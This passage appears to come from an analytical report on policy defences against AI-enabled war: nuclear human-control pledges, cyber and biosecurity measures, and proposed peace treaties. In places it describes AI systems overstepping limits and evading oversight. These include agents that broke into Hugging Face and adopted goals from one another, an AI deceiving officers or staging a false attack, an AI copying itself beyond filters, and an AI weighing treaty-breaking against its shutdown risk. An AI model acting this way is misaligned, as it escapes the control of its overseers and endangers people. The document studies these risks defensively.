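The complaint about benefits is partly fair, because the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament and reducing risk, but it is a weaker reason for rejecting the demand for human control. The resolution notes that Britain and France already promise human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that nuclear states wanted to avoid creating even an informal expectation about how they run their forces. The United States had also turned against such texts more generally. It voted against a wider resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024, Klare (2025)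 reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Efforts to turn the principle into a firmer commitment made little progress in 2026. InDepthNews (2026) reports that negotiators dropped language on AI in nuclear command from the draft outcome of the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. The conference then ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. India would not vote for the resolution, but it endorsed the central idea in October, when it told a UN disarmament debate that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls* (2026).

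### What came out of the Shenzhen summit

Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the United States, China and Russia were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear decisions. The three leaders announced something more general, repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that this dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The two sentences on nuclear weapons that he quotes do not mention AI, although Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* says the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI. President Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from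 unprecedented summit*.

By the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi went further in their own meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". (He said "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's wording is a proposal from Xi, which is weaker than the agreement Bessent described.

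Bessent's version is wider than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, but it is also vaguer. He did not say which actions count as major or what a person has to do to be "involved", so an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends would count as involved. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead in AI (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Seven weeks earlier, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. None of this breaks the agreement, but it suggests that neither government expects the agreement to slow its military use of AI much.

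A less noticed agreement may do more against an AI that tries to provoke a war. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. If an AI staged an attack that the United States blamed on China, American officials could use the channel to ask China whether it was responsible. A denial would help only if the Americans believed it, and China would also deny an attack it had carried out.

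### Why a human in the loop can still be deceived

A rule that a person must approve every launch blocks an AI that has gained control of the launch equipment, but it does very little against an AI that has misled that person. In the false alarm of 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski was a human in the loop, but other sensors, rather than his judgement, exposed the mistake.

A person therefore adds protection mainly when they have information that did not come from the AI. If one AI combines the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the officer who approves it has nothing to compare it with. Mennesson and Harjani add that AI recommendations can look more objective than human ones, so officers under pressure may rely on them too much. An opponent might also have corrupted the system's training data, for instance to make it ignore certain threats, and nobody might notice until a crisis.

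The more useful rule would govern what officers see. A government could require that at least one warning source reach them without passing through the AI, and that reports show which conclusions came from a machine. This costs money, since people have to keep reading raw data that software could summarise. It is also hard to maintain, because commanders add analysis software one program at a time, and it is hard to notice when one of those programs removes the last independent check.

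### Why software is hard to verify

Arms control has traditionally depended on things that inspectors can count. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show which program is running in a command bunker. If inspectors examined the program, they might learn its weaknesses, and its owner could replace it after they left.

AI is harder to check than older software. Engineers can read an ordinary program's rules, but they learn how a trained model behaves mostly by testing it, and the tests may miss the situation that matters. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, for example, GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced a deadline. A government might therefore be unable to verify how its own system would behave, let alone reassure a rival about it.

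Hardware is easier to check. Pravda.Ru lists proposals to physically separate launch systems from networks that run AI, to use mechanical two-key locks, and to pass intelligence to command centres only through one-way data links with human operators. A one-way link makes it harder for an intruder to control a machine remotely, because no reply can come back, but false reports can still pass through it. A state that installs all this equipment still can't prove to others that it has no second system without it.

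Even the older kind of checking has become rarer. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The two governments no longer agree on how many missiles each may have, so they are unlikely to let each other inspect their command software.

### Keeping an AI out of other people's computers

The most direct defence against a cyber weapon is to repair the flaw it uses. This works whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI acting for itself. But owners of old or constantly running equipment often cannot install repairs quickly. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers since September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and from December 2027 it will require them to provide security updates for new products. The law does not cover products made exclusively for defence or national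 security.

Separating critical systems from other networks limits what an intruder can reach after getting in. Manual controls can limit the damage, and engineers in Ukraine used them to restore power after a cyberattack. Separation is rarely complete, because somebody has to update and repair the isolated equipment. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at a plant that was reportedly not connected to the internet. Security rules also vary between industries. American electricity companies must follow enforceable security standards, but in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a requirement for states to check the cybersecurity of water systems after several states and water associations sued.

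AI companies can restrict access to keep their most capable models away from attackers. They can check who their customers are, block dangerous requests, and give security researchers a less restricted version so that they can find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this. The protection is temporary, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks.

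Restricting access also doesn't help when the model itself is the attacker. No outside customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the testers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Stopping such attacks depends on containment and supervision inside the laboratory, including a test network that is actually closed, staff who watch the traffic leaving it, and someone with the authority to stop the run. AISI took three days to notice its own agents' attacks, and laboratories can shorten such delays without knowing the agents' goals.

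Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Neither law specifies who may use a model. The EU act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it protects least against AI-enabled war.

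### Stopping a biological weapon before and after its release

Model safeguards work at the planning stage. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that check questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. These measures depend on the developer running the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters. An AI that had copied itself to someone else's machines would also be running without them.

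Synthesis screening works at the acquisition stage. Companies that synthesise DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. The sequence check does not depend on who the customer is, so it could stop an AI's order as well as a terrorist's. An AI could pass the customer check more easily if it had recruited or deceived someone at a real laboratory.

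The main problem with screening is that some suppliers don't do it. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous order placed with a random supplier would have a 76% chance of being caught. A careful buyer would look for a supplier that doesn't screen, where the chance is zero. Voluntary screening is therefore much better at stopping careless buyers than determined ones.

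Most screening rules have been voluntary or limited to certain buyers. In 2024 the White House told federal agencies to fund only researchers who buy from suppliers that screen, which leaves out privately funded laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory, but it will have no force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

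Two older rules do bind governments. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop or keep biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep such weapons from private groups, but some governments enforce those laws much better than others.

Disease surveillance and stockpiles help after the other measures have failed. If an outbreak doubles every week, discovering it three weeks earlier means the response begins with one eighth as many cases. Stored masks work against many airborne diseases, whereas a stored vaccine usually works against one. Surveillance and stockpiles would help just as much in a natural epidemic, which makes them easier to justify to taxpayers, yet governments still neglect them between emergencies. The United States handed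 out most of its stockpiled masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. The World Health Organization administers international rules that oblige governments to report serious outbreaks quickly, but the United States left the organization in January 2026.

These defences might also make the weapon less attractive. An AI that needs an epidemic to spread quickly has less reason to start one if it expects people to notice early and put on masks.

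### Two proposed treaties

Carayannis and Draper want to deal with all these weapons together by reducing war. Under their Universal Global Peace Treaty, states would agree not to declare or fight wars against one another. The treaty specifically covers nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including war with AI. Members would take complaints about violations to the UN, count the deaths from armed conflict and teach peace in schools. An optional protocol would commit states to ending civil wars through negotiation. The treaty would come into force once 40 UN members had ratified it, even if the great powers had not.

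Their Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention is stricter and is modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention. Members would promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep cyberweapons, or weapons based on artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. A group of academics and peace campaigners drafted the peace treaty. Neither text is in force, and Carayannis and Draper wrote in 2022 that both needed more work before they could go to the UN.

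The convention would be extremely hard to enforce. The biological weapons treaty it is modelled on has no inspectors either, and cyberweapons are harder to detect than biological weapons, which require a laboratory. A cyberweapon may be a few files on an ordinary computer, and defenders use the same tools to test their own networks. States would also have to give up weapons they use constantly, often in secret and short of open war.

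The peace treaty has a better chance of influencing AI-enabled war. Carayannis and Draper argue that states that join it would gradually show one another that their intentions were peaceful, which would weaken the case for attacking a rival before it built a superintelligence. That is plausible for governments that already have fairly good relations, but the states most likely to use an AI for conquest are the least likely to join the treaty or comply with it. Carayannis and Draper accept that one rogue state could defeat the treaty's purpose. They reply that a known violator would face universal condemnation and the strongest resistance, though a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not care.

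### Would a superintelligence keep a treaty it could break?

Carayannis and Draper make a more unusual claim, that the treaty could restrain the AI itself. They base this on conforming instrumentalism, a theory that the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla developed in 2017 from British and American archives on the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Mantilla found that the two governments joined partly because the rules served their interests and partly because of social pressure. British officials thought a civilised state should take the lead. American officials worried about world opinion and wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union did, but they failed.

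Carayannis and Draper think similar pressures might work on a superintelligence. An AI built in a peaceful country such as Iceland, which has no army, might absorb that country's values and refuse to fight. An AI that saw itself as a member of the international community might fear disgrace. Even an AI ordered to conquer might take the treaty as evidence that humanity really wants peace, and suspect that politicians had tampered with its goals. They also suggest inviting a young superintelligence to sign the treaty.

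An AI that needed people's help could have a self-interested reason to keep a weapons treaty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the treaty brings it electricity, chips and other help worth 1 unit a month, while breaking it brings a single gain of 5 units and ends the help. If the AI runs a 5% risk of shutdown each month, it can expect an average of 20 months of help, worth 20 units, so it gains more by keeping the treaty. At a 50% risk, it can expect only 2 units of help and gains more by breaking the treaty.

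This is a problem for the proposal, because the hunted young AI has the strongest motive to use these weapons and the least to gain from a good reputation. An AI that dominates the world has no reason to protect its reputation, since it could break the treaty and take the electricity anyway. Self-interest would restrain an AI between these extremes, fairly safe from shutdown but still dependent on people. Governments could try to keep an AI in that position, for example by offering it a reliable deal, but its need for electricity would then restrain it more than the treaty would.

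An AI might instead keep a treaty because it values keeping promises. In that case its developers would already have solved much of the alignment problem, and the treaty would only show it which promises people consider important, though that could still be useful. But an AI that learned about treaties from human writing would also learn how often governments break them. It would know that 118 states voted for human control of nuclear weapons and that no nuclear-armed state was among them.

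Mantilla's evidence also covers two human governments and mainly explains why they joined. He treats the decision to comply as a separate one. Officials have colleagues, voters and reputations, whereas an AI might not care what anybody thought of it, or might care what the wrong group thought, such as other AIs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face adopted goals from one another, which looks like a kind of social conformity.

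Carayannis and Draper conclude that their treaty is probably the only social measure that could dissuade a superintelligence from a war for global domination. Their article gives reasons why an AI might respect a treaty, but none of them shows that it would. They also concede that there is probably little hope for much of humanity if a superintelligence is purely realist, meaning that it keeps agreements only while they suit it, and this is exactly the kind of AI that instrumental convergence predicts.

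### What each measure depends on

The measures fall into rough groups according to whose good behaviour they need.

| Measure | Against an AI acting for itself | Against an AI serving a state | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation and locks on nuclear systems | Strong against a break-in, weak against deception | Weak, since the state holds the keys | Careful upkeep |
| Independent warning sensors | Good against false alarms | Good for the state under threat | Officers must have time to compare them |
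| Promises of human control | Helpful only if states withhold access | Good if the state keeps its word | An honest government |
| Repairing software flaws | Useful | Useful | Speed |
| Restricted access to models | Weak if the model is the attacker | Weak if the state has its own model | Developers must keep their lead |
| Synthesis screening | Useful | Weak, since a state can make its own DNA | Nearly every supplier must take part |
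| Disease surveillance and stockpiles | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Steady funding |
| Treaties that an AI chooses to respect | Unknown | Unknown | A well-behaved AI |

Several measures work regardless of an AI's goals, but the government that might misuse the AI controls them. A state can open its own locks, reconnect its own networks and order its own laboratories to ignore a screening rule. Technical barriers therefore help more against AI-directed war than against AI-enabled war, which deterrence, domestic law and agreements between governments still have to restrain, however weak they are. The European laws on AI and software security exclude military systems, so even more depends on what each armed force decides for itself.

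A government can protect its own decisions whether or not rivals such as Russia or China do the same. It can keep one radar channel that no AI has processed and train officers to read it. The channel would be just as useful if a false alarm came from a broken chip instead of a hostile AI.
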